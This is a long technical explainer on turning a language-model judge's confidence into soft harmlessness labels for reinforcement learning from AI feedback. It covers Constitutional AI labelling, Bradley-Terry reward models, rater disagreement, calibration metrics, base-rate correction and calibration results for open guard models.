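# Calibrating a language-model judge's confidence for soft harmlessness labels

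## How a judge's confidence becomes a harmlessness label

Developers first train a language model to continue text, then train it further to follow instructions and decline to help people do harm. A common method for this later training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a second model learns to predict their picks. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

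Having human annotators read the responses is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use another language model, called the judge, which gets the same two responses and answers the same question. The method is then called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that a judge's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

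Unlike an annotator's click, a judge's answer comes with a probability. If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.7, the developer can train on 0.7 instead of rounding it up to 1. A training target like 0.7 is a soft label, and a plain 0 or 1 is a hard label. Soft labels are attractive for harmlessness because many cases are close calls. However, answers to which the judge assigns 0.7 are not necessarily right 70% of the time.

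### The steps of AI feedback

The usual pipeline, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out for statisticians, runs like this when the judge is a model and the subject is harm:

1. The developer collects prompts, many of them written to provoke bad behaviour, and samples two responses to each.
2. The judge receives the prompt, both responses and an instruction about what to look for, and answers which response is less harmful.
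3. The developer turns the answer into a label, a number between 0 and 1 for the claim that response A is less harmful than response B.
4. A reward model trains on these labels. It is usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that gives a single score per response.
5. The policy, which is the language model that the developer actually wants to improve, writes new responses. The reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point.

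Step 4 needs some mathematics, because nobody ever gives the reward model a correct score for a response. It gets only comparisons. The standard link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that A beats B depends only on the reward gap, the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A gap of 0 between the two scores corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 to about 0.73 and a gap of 3 to about 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to move this probability, q, toward the pair's label, p. The loss is −p log q − (1−p) log(1−q), which is smallest when q equals p. With a soft label, the loss is therefore lowest at a specific finite gap, but with a hard label of 1 it keeps falling as the gap grows.

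Liu and colleagues describe AI feedback as replacing the probability that a human would prefer A with a model's estimate of it. Any bias or overconfidence in that estimate becomes part of the objective.

### The labelling step in Constitutional AI

The practice of training on a judge's probability of harmlessness goes back to Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without using human labels about harm. The only human input on harm was a short list of written principles, the "constitution", and a few worked examples. They first had a model criticise and rewrite its own responses in light of the principles, then finetuned a pretrained model on the rewrites. The resulting model generated the response pairs for the labelling step.

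The judge in the main version was a pretrained language model with no training as a chat assistant. Its prompt contained a handful of solved examples, followed by a multiple-choice question in the same format. The question consisted of the conversation, one principle, the two responses marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". Under one of the principles, the judge had to choose the less harmful response, described as the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

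The judge did not have to write anything. The researchers read off the log-probability that it gave to (A) as the next piece of text, did the same for (B), and rescaled the two so that they summed to 1. Suppose the log-probabilities are −1.2 for (A) and −2.1 for (B). Then:

- the raw probabilities are e^−1.2 ≈ 0.301 and e^−2.1 ≈ 0.122
- their sum is about 0.424, and the remaining 0.576 belongs to continuations that are neither (A) nor (B)
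- the label for (A) is 0.301 / 0.424 ≈ 0.71, and the label for (B) is 0.29

The rescaling discards the 0.576, so the label depends only on the difference of 0.9 between the two log-probabilities. Had they been −5.8 and −6.7, the judge would have put less than half a percent probability on the two permitted answers combined, but the label would still have been 0.71. The Bradley-Terry formula also assigns a reward gap of 0.9 to a probability of 0.71, so the difference between the judge's two log-probabilities becomes the reward model's target for the difference between the two responses' rewards.

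For each comparison, the researchers drew one principle at random from a set of 16. They found that this gave a notably more robust reward model than using the same principle throughout. Each label still reflects a single principle and its particular wording, and the differences between principles average out only when the reward model is fitted to the whole dataset.

The judge labelled 182,831 pairs in this way, one for each prompt meant to elicit harm. People wrote 42,496 of those prompts, and a language model wrote the other 140,335. The researchers combined these comparisons with 135,296 human-labelled comparisons for helpfulness and trained one reward model on both sets, so about 57% of its training comparisons came from the judge. Crowdworkers later rated the finished assistant as more harmless than assistants trained on human labels about harm.

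Bai and colleagues expected the judge's probabilities to be reliable because of earlier work on multiple-choice questions, and they reported that soft labels worked much better than hard ones. When they let the judge reason in writing before it answered, its probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, and the researchers had to clamp them.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues used nearly the same method at Google with PaLM 2, reading the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2". They ran each pair twice, reversing the order of the responses the second time, and averaged the results. Human raters called 88% of the final policy's responses harmless, against 76% for a policy trained on human feedback and 64% for the model before reinforcement learning.

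That is good evidence that a judge's labels can train a safer model. It is much weaker evidence that the probabilities are calibrated, because a reward model can learn something useful from labels that favor the right response but give it the wrong probability. Their check on the labels doesn't test calibration either, because they rounded each soft label before comparing it with human annotations, so that 0.6 became 1. A judge that put 0.51 on every choice would score the same as one that put 0.99 on the same choices. Agreement on harmlessness was roughly 69% to 72%, depending on the prompt.

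### One response or two

The labels so far are pairwise, and each gives the probability that one response is less harmful than another. A pointwise label gives the probability that a single response is harmful. Either kind can be hard or soft.

The difference between pairwise and pointwise labels matters more for harm than for most qualities. A sensible pairwise label is about 0.5 for two polite refusals to explain how to poison someone, and also about 0.5 for two equally detailed sets of poisoning instructions. Pointwise labels would separate the cases, with something like 0.01 for each refusal and 0.99 for each set of instructions. Lee, Phatale and colleagues ran into this problem when they evaluated their policies. Many responses were equally safe and raters had trouble ranking them, so the researchers asked for a separate harmless or harmful verdict on each one.

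A soft pairwise label of 0.95 means that the judge is nearly sure which response is less harmful, not that the other response is much worse. The two may be identical except for one rude word. Training on that label pushes a Bradley-Terry reward model toward the same wide gap in reward whether the difference in harm is small or large.

### Rewards straight from the judge

A pointwise judgment makes it possible to skip the reward model. Lee, Phatale and colleagues proposed this because a reward model goes stale: it learns from responses that the policy wrote at the start, and the policy soon writes differently. In their direct version the judge rates each new response from 1 to 10 during training. The researchers take the probability of each score token, rescale the ten probabilities to sum to 1, and compute the expected score:

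s = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + … + 10·P(10)

If the judge assigns probability 0.1 to a score of 6, 0.2 to 7, 0.4 to 8 and 0.3 to 9, the expected score is 7.9. A final step rescales the expected score to a range from −1 to 1 to give the reward. If the rescaling is linear, 7.9 becomes about 0.53.

The expected score is the mean of the judge's distribution, so it discards the spread. A judge that splits its probability evenly between 5 and 6 gives an expected score of 5.5, and so does one that splits it evenly between 1 and 10. This is probably tolerable when scoring a news summary, but it is a problem when a response could be either excellent advice or a serious hazard, because a middling score doesn't distinguish between them.

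The researchers tested direct scoring on summaries and helpful dialogue, but not on harmlessness. On summaries, human raters preferred the policy trained with direct scoring 60% of the time over one trained through a reward model with the same small judge.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge's confidence as a soft harmlessness label. Its main judge, a commercial model called Jev, answers a fixed yes-or-no question about whether a response meaningfully helps to cause harm, and returns the probability p that the answer is yes. On harmful prompts, the reward is 1 − p. A response that Jev rates 3% likely to be harmful gets 0.97, and one that it rates 45% likely gets 0.55. A hard reward with a cutoff at 0.5 would give both a 1. On other prompts, the reward combines an expected helpfulness score with a deduction for refusing. In two training runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,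 a small open model, the success rate of attacks from the HarmBench test set fell from 28.7% to 1.7% and 3.3%.

The direct version uses the judge's confidence as the policy's reward, so an error of 0.2 in the confidence for a response is an error of 0.2 in its reward. Training a reward model instead pools thousands of labels, and some of their errors cancel.

Large developers also use graded signals about single responses, although these are not always probabilities. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the safety training that OpenAI used for GPT-5. One reward model scores a response from 0 to 1 for compliance with the safety policy, another scores it from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A very helpful response (0.9) with a borderline violation (0.5) gets a reward of 0.45, which is less than the 0.6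 for a fully compliant response (1.0) that offers only a moderately useful alternative (0.6). A compliance score of 0.5 means a mild violation, not even odds of harm as it would in Jev's output. Both kinds of score go into training in much the same way, but only Jev's could be checked by counting how many of the responses given a 0.5 are harmful.

Anthropic still uses its general approach from 2022, but has changed much around it. In January 2026, it published a new constitution for its Claude models and explained that Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. It did not specify whether those rankings include probabilities. Hired workers also still choose between responses and evaluate safety, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

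### What it means for the number to be right

A judge is calibrated if, among the claims to which it gives probability p, a fraction p are true. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.7 that response A is the less harmful one in each of 1,000 pairs. If the judge is calibrated, A is less harmful in about 700 of them. If the count is 550, the judge is overconfident, and if it is 900, the judge is underconfident.

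Everything a soft label adds to a hard one depends on the judge's confidence matching its accuracy. Suppose a judge gives 0.95 to 1,000 pairs and 0.6 to another 1,000, and is correct on 750 pairs in each group. Training on these labels pushes the reward model toward a reward gap of 2.9 in the first group and 0.4 in the second, when the right target for both is 1.1. The reward model is therefore trained to learn a difference between the groups that reflects the judge's confidence and has nothing to do with harm.

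Calibration is not enough. A judge that answers 0.5 to every pair, with the order of the responses shuffled, is perfectly calibrated but useless. A calibrated judge can also miss harmful responses. Of 1,000 responses that it rates 3% likely to be harmful, about 30 are harmful, and under a reward of 1 − p each of them receives 0.97. On a human-labelled test set, Lee, Moon and colleagues measured an average gap of 1.4 percentage points between Jev's confidence and its accuracy, compared with 4.9 for Llama-Guard-3 and 5.6 for WildGuard, two open models built only to classify text as safe or unsafe. Jev still labelled 30 of the 267 harmful responses safe with a confidence of 0.93 or more.

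A judge's calibration also depends on the cases it judges. Bai and colleagues found their judge's probabilities reasonably well calibrated on comparison questions that the researchers had written themselves, a few hundred at most. The training labels, however, were for pairs of model responses to provocative prompts, and a judge that is well calibrated on the researchers' questions can still be poorly calibrated on those pairs.

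## What the real chance of harm is, and how calibration is measured

A judge's estimate of harm is harder to check than a weather forecast because harm is harder to observe than rain. A judge's 0.7 can be exactly right under one definition of "the chance that this response is harmful" and badly wrong under another.

### Rater shares, policies and sampled answers

The phrase can refer to the share of some population of people who would call the response harmful. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, train judges to predict such shares for pairs of responses, and their formal definition carries over to single ones. Let x be a response together with its prompt. Pick a rater at random, and let Y be 1 if that rater calls the response harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

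Y | x ~ Bernoulli(p*(x))

A Bernoulli variable equals 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. Here that probability is p*(x), the share of raters who would call the response harmful. All the randomness comes from the choice of rater, and each rater may be quite certain. Nobody observes p*(x) directly, but the fraction of m randomly sampled raters who call the response harmful is an unbiased estimate of it, with a standard error of √(p*(1−p*)/m). For a true share of 0.7, the standard error is 0.20 with five raters and 0.05 with a hundred.

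A developer may care more about a written policy on harm than about public opinion. Under a fixed policy, a response either breaks the rules or doesn't, so the true label is 0 or 1. A probability of 0.7 expresses the judge's uncertainty about that label, and we can check such probabilities only over many responses.

A vote share can stand in for the chance of a violation only if it is calibrated, which voting does not guarantee. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) states this condition for multiple-choice questions. Among the questions where 60% of votes go to some answer, that answer must be correct 60% of the time.

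Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, estimate something else again, which is the chance that a model will produce a harmful answer given the first few tokens it has written. For each such beginning they sampled 16 continuations of up to 512 tokens and had a classifier mark every completed answer as safe or unsafe. The target is the unsafe share:

C = (1/16) · (J(R₁) + J(R₂) + … + J(R₁₆))

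where J(R) is 1 if the classifier marks answer R as unsafe and 0 if it doesn't. They then trained a guard model to predict C from the probabilities that the answering model gave to its possible next tokens. After ten tokens from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the guard's average calibration error on one dataset was 0.025, against 0.42 for Llama-Guard3. Much of that difference probably comes from the task, because Llama-Guard3 classifies the text in front of it and doesn't forecast how the text will continue.

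Classifier errors and sampling noise also make the target less accurate. On a test set with existing labels, the classifier flagged 94.4% of unsafe answers and 5.8% of safe ones. If those rates hold for the continuations, a beginning that never leads to harm still gets a target of about 0.06. Targets based on 16 continuations typically differed by 0.07 from targets based on 128, and 3.6% fell on the other side of the safe/unsafe threshold.

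ProbGuard's probability is useful for stopping a bad answer early, but it describes a model and a prompt rather than a finished response. Suppose eight of the 16 continuations are polite refusals and the other eight are working instructions for a bomb. C is 0.5, but hardly any rater would be unsure about any of the 16, so 0.5 would be a poor training label for each of them. A pointwise harmlessness label has to refer to either the rater share or the policy.

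### How much people disagree about safety

The choice between a rater share and a policy label would hardly matter if raters nearly always agreed. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has unusually good data on agreement, with 104 ratings per conversation where most datasets have three to five. It covers 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. All of them were assessed by 123 raters in the United States, 19 of whom were later removed for careless work. Each rater answered 16 safety questions about a conversation, and a single "yes" made the verdict unsafe. Of the 36,400 verdicts, just over 60% were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

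Those totals don't show how divided the raters were, since the raters could have unanimously judged a third of the conversations unsafe. In-house trust and safety experts had labelled the same conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of them. The experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. If a judge reproduced the crowd's majority verdict perfectly, the share of conversations it called unsafe would therefore be 26 percentage points lower than the experts' share. The gap exists even though the crowd's definition of unsafe was broad enough that a "yes" to a question about promoting brands counted.

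DICES also has a larger set of 990 conversations, with at least 58 raters each. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used it to train a small classifier, once on majority labels and once on the full rater shares. Kohli measured the mismatch between predictions and the actual split of raters with the KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. It was 0.323 after training on majority labels and 0.054 after training on shares, so the majority labels had lost a lot of information about the split. Three raters per conversation were enough for 90% of that improvement, but for only 62% of the improvement in predicting which conversations divide people. It took 20 raters to reach 90% on that second measure.

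*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings varied most for prompts of middling to fairly high harm, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. The researchers deliberately chose borderline prompts and collected ratings of prompts, not responses, so their data can't give a typical rate of disagreement about a chatbot's answers. But soft labels are most useful in borderline cases.

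The rater share depends on who the raters are. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) tested this on the 350 DICES conversations. For each demographic group, they divided the agreement within the group by its agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 suggests a shared view. To rule out chance, they repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculated the ratios. Some groups differed significantly from the rest. In PluriHarms, Li, Mire and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings and more educated people gave lower ones. Still, features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, while features of the raters explained only 2%, or 7% when they allowed those features to interact. The prompt matters much more than the rater, but p*(x) has no definite value until someone chooses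 a population of raters.

### Majority labels can make a good judge look bad

Suppose 70% of raters call each of 100 responses harmful, and a judge gives every response a 0.7 probability of being harmful. The judge's calibration error is zero when measured against the rater shares. If majority labels replace the shares, all 100 responses are labeled "harmful", the observed frequency of harm is 1.0, and the judge's calibration error is 0.3. The judge would have to answer 1.0 every time to bring that error to zero.

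The judge's apparent calibration error also depends on how many raters vote on each response. With one rater per response, about 70 of the 100 labels are "harmful" and the judge appears well calibrated. A majority vote of three raters labels about 78 responses harmful, and a majority vote of five labels about 84, so the apparent error rises to 0.08 and then 0.14.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed the problem in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using real data in which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from another. A predictor that reproduced the human shares had an error of 0.25 against majority labels, while an ordinary trained classifier had an error of 0.14. Kohli found a similar reversal with trained models on the same kind of task. Against majority labels, a model trained on hard labels had an error of 0.036 and one trained on rater shares had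 an error of 0.098. Against the rater shares, the first model's error was 0.090 and the second's was 0.031.

Majority labels are sometimes the right reference, though. If a policy settles the question and the 30% who dissent have misread it, the response is a violation, and a judge that gives such responses a 0.7 probability of violation is underconfident. A calibration figure is hard to interpret unless the report states what counted as the truth.

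### Three ways to score a probability

The usual scores all compare the judge's harm probability p_i for response i with a label y_i, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. For N responses:

- ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |ȳ_b − p̄_b|
- Brier score = (1/N) · Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²
- log loss = −(1/N) · Σ_i [y_i ln p_i + (1−y_i) ln(1−p_i)]

The expected calibration error (ECE) is computed by grouping responses with similar probabilities into bins and averaging the gap between the mean label ȳ_b and the mean probability p̄_b in each bin b, weighted by the number of responses n_b. The Brier score and log loss need no bins because they are computed for each response separately. Lower values are better for all three measures. Log loss has the same form as the loss used to train a Bradley-Terry reward model.

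Take ten responses in two groups of five. Four are harmful in group 1 and one is harmful in group 2. Three imaginary judges score them:

| Judge | Probability in group 1 | Probability in group 2 | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Extreme | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.93 |

The constant judge also has an ECE of 0, because it predicts the overall rate for every item. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that this is enough to push ECE toward zero. The Brier score and log loss don't have this weakness. Both are proper scoring rules, which means their expected value is lowest when the judge reports the true probability.

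The extreme judge beats the constant judge on one proper score, the Brier score, but loses to it on the other, log loss. A confident mistake can add at most 1 to the Brier sum. It adds 4.6 to the log-loss sum if the judge gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.99, and this penalty grows without limit as the probability nears 1.

The Brier score also splits into parts that say more than the total. Kohli uses the standard split:

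Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between probability and frequency within bins, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how far the bins' frequencies spread around the overall rate of harm. Uncertainty is the variance of the labels, which no judge can change. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16 for the moderate judge and 0.036 − 0.09 + 0.25 ≈ 0.20 for the extreme judge. Both have the same resolution, so the extreme judge separates harmful from harmless responses just as well and only needs its probabilities rescaled. The constant judge has a resolution of 0, which rescaling cannot increase.

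When raters disagree, the Brier score has a floor. If the share who call a response harmful is p* and the judge gives p, the expected score against one random rater's verdict is

(p − p*)² + p*(1 − p*)

The second term is the raters' disagreement. At p* = 0.7 it equals 0.21, so a judge that correctly reports 0.7 would get a Brier score of 0.21 against yes-or-no labels but 0 against the share itself. Huang and colleagues score against shares, so their guard's Brier score of 0.014 for Qwen3-8B can't be compared with scores against yes-or-no labels.

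A low ECE doesn't imply a good match to the rater shares either. Suppose the share of raters who call a response harmful is 100% for half of the responses and 40% for the other half. A judge that gives every response 0.7 is calibrated, since 70% of all verdicts are "harmful", but it is off by 0.3 on each response. Li, Li and colleagues therefore report the squared distance from the rater share separately from ECE.

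### Confidence in the verdict is not the harm probability

Many studies measure the calibration of the judge's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its more likely verdict, rather than the calibration of the harm probability p. They compare this confidence with how often the verdict is correct. With two possible verdicts, the confidence is max(p, 1−p). *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a comparison of language models as content moderators, uses this quantity. Harm probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 both become a confidence of 0.9, so calibration errors at the two probabilities can cancel.

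Suppose a judge assigns a probability of harm, p, of 0.9 to 100 responses, of which 80 are harmful, and 0.1 to another 100, of which none are. Its confidence in each verdict is 0.9, and it is correct on 80 of the first hundred and all of the second, or 90% overall, so its expected calibration error (ECE) for confidence is 0. But the correct soft labels were 0.8 for the first group and 0 for the second, so the judge overstated the chance of harm by 0.1 on every response. A pointwise soft label uses p, so p has to be calibrated.

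This problem mostly doesn't affect pairwise labels. Which response is called A is arbitrary, and if the developer runs each pair in both orders and averages the results, every 0.9 for one response comes with a 0.1 for the other. The errors at 0.9 and 0.1 are then equal in size and opposite in sign, so a calibrated confidence implies a calibrated label.

Class-conditional calibration error is computed separately for harmful and harmless responses, so it can reveal errors that cancel when the two are combined. In the example, the judge was right about all 80 harmful responses with a confidence of 0.9, so it was underconfident by 0.1. With the same confidence, it was right about 100 of the 120 harmless responses, or 83%, so it was overconfident by 0.07. Real differences can be far larger. For Llama-3.1-8B, Hu measured an error of 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones.

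Class-conditional calibration error is useful for diagnosis but shouldn't be a target, because even a judge with perfectly calibrated harm probabilities can have a lot of it. If a judge gives 100 responses a harm probability of 0.9 and another 100 a probability of 0.3, it is perfectly calibrated when 90 of the first group and 30 of the second are harmful. Among those 120 harmful responses, however, the judge is correct on 90 with a confidence of 0.9 and wrong on 30 with a confidence of 0.7, so the class-conditional ECE is 0.25. The judge has to be wrong about some harmful responses if it can't tell them from harmless ones.

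### When harm is rarer than in the test set

Safety test sets often contain about as many harmful items as harmless ones. This balance stops a judge from scoring well by flagging everything, but it also makes the judge's calibration depend on a mix that rarely occurs elsewhere.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless responses. The judge assigns a 0.8 probability of harm to 400 of the harmful responses and 100 of the harmless ones. This score is calibrated, because 400 of those 500 responses, or 80%, are harmful. Now suppose the judge scores another 2,000 responses, of which only 5% are harmful, and scores each kind as it did before. It gives 0.8 to 40% of the 100 harmful responses, which is 40, and to 10% of the 1,900 harmless ones, which is 190. Only 40 of these 230 responses are harmful, so the correct probability is about 0.17.

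The general correction multiplies the odds by the change in the overall odds of harm. If π is the harmful share in the test set and π′ the share where the judge will work,

p′/(1−p′) = p/(1−p) · [π′/(1−π′)] / [π/(1−π)]

In the example, the odds of 4 become 4 × (0.05/0.95) ≈ 0.21, which is a probability of 0.17 again. This correction subtracts 2.94 from the logit (the logarithm of the odds) of every answer.

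The formula assumes that only the mix of harmful and harmless responses changes, which is often false. The harmless items in a safety benchmark may have been written to sound dangerous, which makes them harder to judge than ordinary harmless responses. If the judge gave 0.8 to only 1% of ordinary harmless responses instead of 10%, the count would be 40 harmful against 19 harmless, and the correct probability would be 0.68. A labelled sample of the responses the judge will see is more useful than the correction.

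Training also changes the mix of harmful and harmless responses, because a policy that improves produces fewer harmful ones. If the harmful share of training responses fell from 28.7% to 1.7%, as the success rate of attacks did in one of the runs with Jev, and nothing else changed, a score of 0.8 that was calibrated at the start would correspond to a real chance of harm of about 0.15 by the end. This affects pairwise labels less, because when the order is random, response A is the less harmful one in half of the pairs however common harm is, although the proportion of close calls can still change.

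### Bins and sample size

ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the bins, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers rarely justify the choice. Wide bins can hide errors that cancel out. If a judge gives 0.82 to 100 responses, of which 92 are harmful, and 0.98 to another 100, of which 88 are harmful, a single bin from 0.8 to 1 has a mean probability of 0.90 and a harm frequency of 0.90, so it adds nothing to the ECE.

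Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each contains few responses and chance alone creates gaps. If a bin holds ten responses that each have a true probability of harm of 0.5, the observed frequency of harm will miss 0.5 by 0.12 on average, even if the judge's probabilities are exactly right. With 1,000 responses in the bin, the average miss is 0.013. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so chance gaps add up instead of cancelling, and small samples make judges look worse calibrated than they are.

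With bins of equal width, the middle bins are often nearly empty because many judges put most of their probabilities close to 0 or 1. Equal-mass bins avoid this because each contains the same number of responses. Computing both is a useful check. Hu did so on roughly 1,400 items and got nearly the same figures for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.368 (95% interval 0.343 to 0.395) and 0.367.

No choice of bins helps much at the extremes, where data are scarcest. If a judge gives 100 responses a label of 0.01 each, and that label is right, the expected number of harmful responses is 1. Finding none is the most likely result if the label should have been 0.001, but it also happens about 37% of the time when 0.01 is right. The two labels differ by only 0.009, so confusing them barely changes ECE. But a Bradley-Terry model trained on pairwise labels learns a reward gap of 4.6 from a label of 0.01 and 6.9 from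 a label of 0.001.

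## Probabilities read from the verdict token

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A judge that answers "unsafe" has therefore already computed the probability of "unsafe". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that this is the only confidence signal nobody has to elicit. It also takes little compute, because it needs only a single pass through the model.

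### From raw scores to a probability

The developer first fixes the answer format so that the verdict is one token at a known position. Guard models are already trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe", or "yes" or "no". For a general-purpose model, the developer has to specify the format in the prompt. Hu asked for a short structured answer in which (A) meant flagging the content and (B) meant leaving it alone. He then read the probabilities just after the fixed text that introduces the judgment, where the next token should be one of the two letters.

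At that position the model outputs a raw score, z, for every token in its vocabulary. Papers often call these scores logits, although a single score isn't the logarithm of any odds. The developer keeps the scores of the allowed verdicts, ignores the rest, and rescales:

p(unsafe) = e^z_unsafe / (e^z_unsafe + e^z_safe) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_unsafe − z_safe))

The difference between the two scores is the logit of p. A difference of 2.2 gives a p of 0.90, a difference of 5 gives 0.993, and a difference of 10 gives 0.99995.

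### What the number leaves out

Some of the tokens that the rescaling discards may also be verdicts. In many vocabularies, "unsafe" and "Unsafe" are different tokens. Suppose a judge gives 0.30 to "unsafe", 0.25 to "Unsafe", 0.35 to "safe" and 0.02 to "Safe". Reading only the lower-case tokens gives a harm probability of 0.30/0.65 = 0.46. Counting both spellings of each verdict gives 0.55/0.92 = 0.60, which moves the label from below one half to above it. A vocabulary may also split a verdict into several tokens, and the developer then has to multiply their probabilities.

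A chat model may not begin its response with a verdict. *My Answer is C* (2024) compares the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models with their written answers and finds that the two often disagree. The paper raises particular doubts about sensitive questions, where the model is likely to refuse. The most probable first token might then be the "I" of "I can't help with that", and the label would depend on the ratio of the small probabilities left for the two verdict tokens.

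The mismatch varies by model. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports results on MMLU, a four-option exam on which guessing scores 25%. The instruction-tuned Gemma-7B scored 30.2% when graded by its first-token probabilities and 50.8% when graded by its written answers. Mistral-7B scored 53.2% and 53.6%, respectively.

Nearly everything a harm judge reads is sensitive, so the total probability of the allowed verdicts is worth checking. A developer can record it next to each label and distrust the labels for which it is low. Supplying the opening of the judge's answer, as Hu did, also helps, but the probability then applies to an answer the judge might not have started by itself. That was probably a minor issue for Hu's models, since only 2 of 8,388 outputs failed to follow the format.

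Developers who rent a judge through an API may not get the probabilities. In 2025 Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, listed token log-probabilities as unsupported for reasoning models. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an error message to the same effect for the GPT-5 series. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted confidence scores for classification could get log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off, but not when forcing the answer into a fixed structure, which a judge's verdict needs. Hu had to leave the token-probability results for gpt-5.4-mini blank. Developers who judge with an open model or their own model do not have this problem.

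### The early evidence from multiple-choice questions

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that question-answering models such as T5 performed well but were not well calibrated. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic reported much better calibration. They tested pretrained models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on MMLU, BIG Bench and three other sets of questions. The prompt labelled each option with a letter, and the model had only to give the letter of its answer.

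When models answered with a letter, the largest models' probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies, even on logic questions that were hard for them. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included five solved examples. It was worse when the model had to write out the whole answer instead of a letter, because the probability was then split between wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington".

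A pairwise harmlessness question has the same form, two visible options each with a letter, so Bai and colleagues had reason to expect good calibration from their judge. It is less clear that the result extends to pointwise labels. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely. Comparing concrete options is easier than deciding whether any of them is right, and assigning a pointwise label is closer to the second task.

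The researchers also showed the models one proposed answer at a time and asked whether it was true. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. This is a problem for pointwise harm labels, most of which should be near 0 or 1. When the proposed answers were the model's own, calibration was poor unless the prompt contained solved examples, perhaps because a model tends to find its own answers plausible. A judge could be poorly calibrated for the same reason if it comes from the same pretrained model as the policy it judges.

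A harm judge in practice might be less well calibrated than the models in these experiments, for two reasons. The solved examples came from the test sets, so the models saw the same kind of questions they were about to answer. The models were also only pretrained, and the researchers warned that models with preference training would be less well calibrated.

Bai and colleagues found a 52-billion-parameter judge reasonably calibrated by plotting its probabilities against how often it was right. They had written 221 older comparisons, on which models already scored well above 90%, and 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. Some of the harder ones favoured a harmless and helpful answer over an evasive one.

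The researchers gave no error figure, and the plot had too few comparisons to support a precise one. If it covered all 438 comparisons in ten equal bins, each bin would hold about 44. In a bin with a true frequency of 0.7, the observed frequency would fall between 0.56 and 0.84 in 95% of samples. If the plot covered only the 217 new comparisons, the range would be 0.51 to 0.89. The plot is good evidence against gross overconfidence on these questions, but it could easily have come from a judge whose answers were correct only 60% of the time when it gave them a probability of 0.7.

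### Nine guard models on twelve benchmarks

Larger studies followed, but they measured pointwise verdicts. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine open guard models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on twelve public benchmarks in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. Some of the benchmarks test whether a guard can identify harmful user prompts, and others test this for model responses. Only the response results bear directly on harmlessness labels. To get them, the researchers used four main human-labeled sets of about 600 to 2,000 responses each and computed ECE from the guard's confidence in its verdict.

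They also used responses to jailbreak attacks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They split the responses by the model that wrote them and kept ten groups. The table gives each guard's average ECE on the four main sets and its lowest and highest ECE among the ten groups.

| Guard model | Average ECE, main sets | Lowest by writer | Highest by writer |
|---|---|---|---|
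| MD-Judge | 11.4% | 14.4% (Qwen) | 26.2% (Koala) |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 17.8% | 3.0% (Qwen) | 30.1% (Solar) |
| WildGuard | 18.8% | 9.2% (Qwen) | 37.3% (Koala) |
| Aegis-Guard-Permissive | 19.4% | 17.4% (Qwen) | 36.3% (Starling) |
| Llama-Guard | 22.7% | 10.5% (Llama2) | 49.4% (Solar) |
| Llama-Guard2 | 23.2% | 5.8% (Qwen) | 39.4% (Zephyr) |
| Llama-Guard3 | 24.0% | 17.1% (Qwen) | 36.5% (Koala) |
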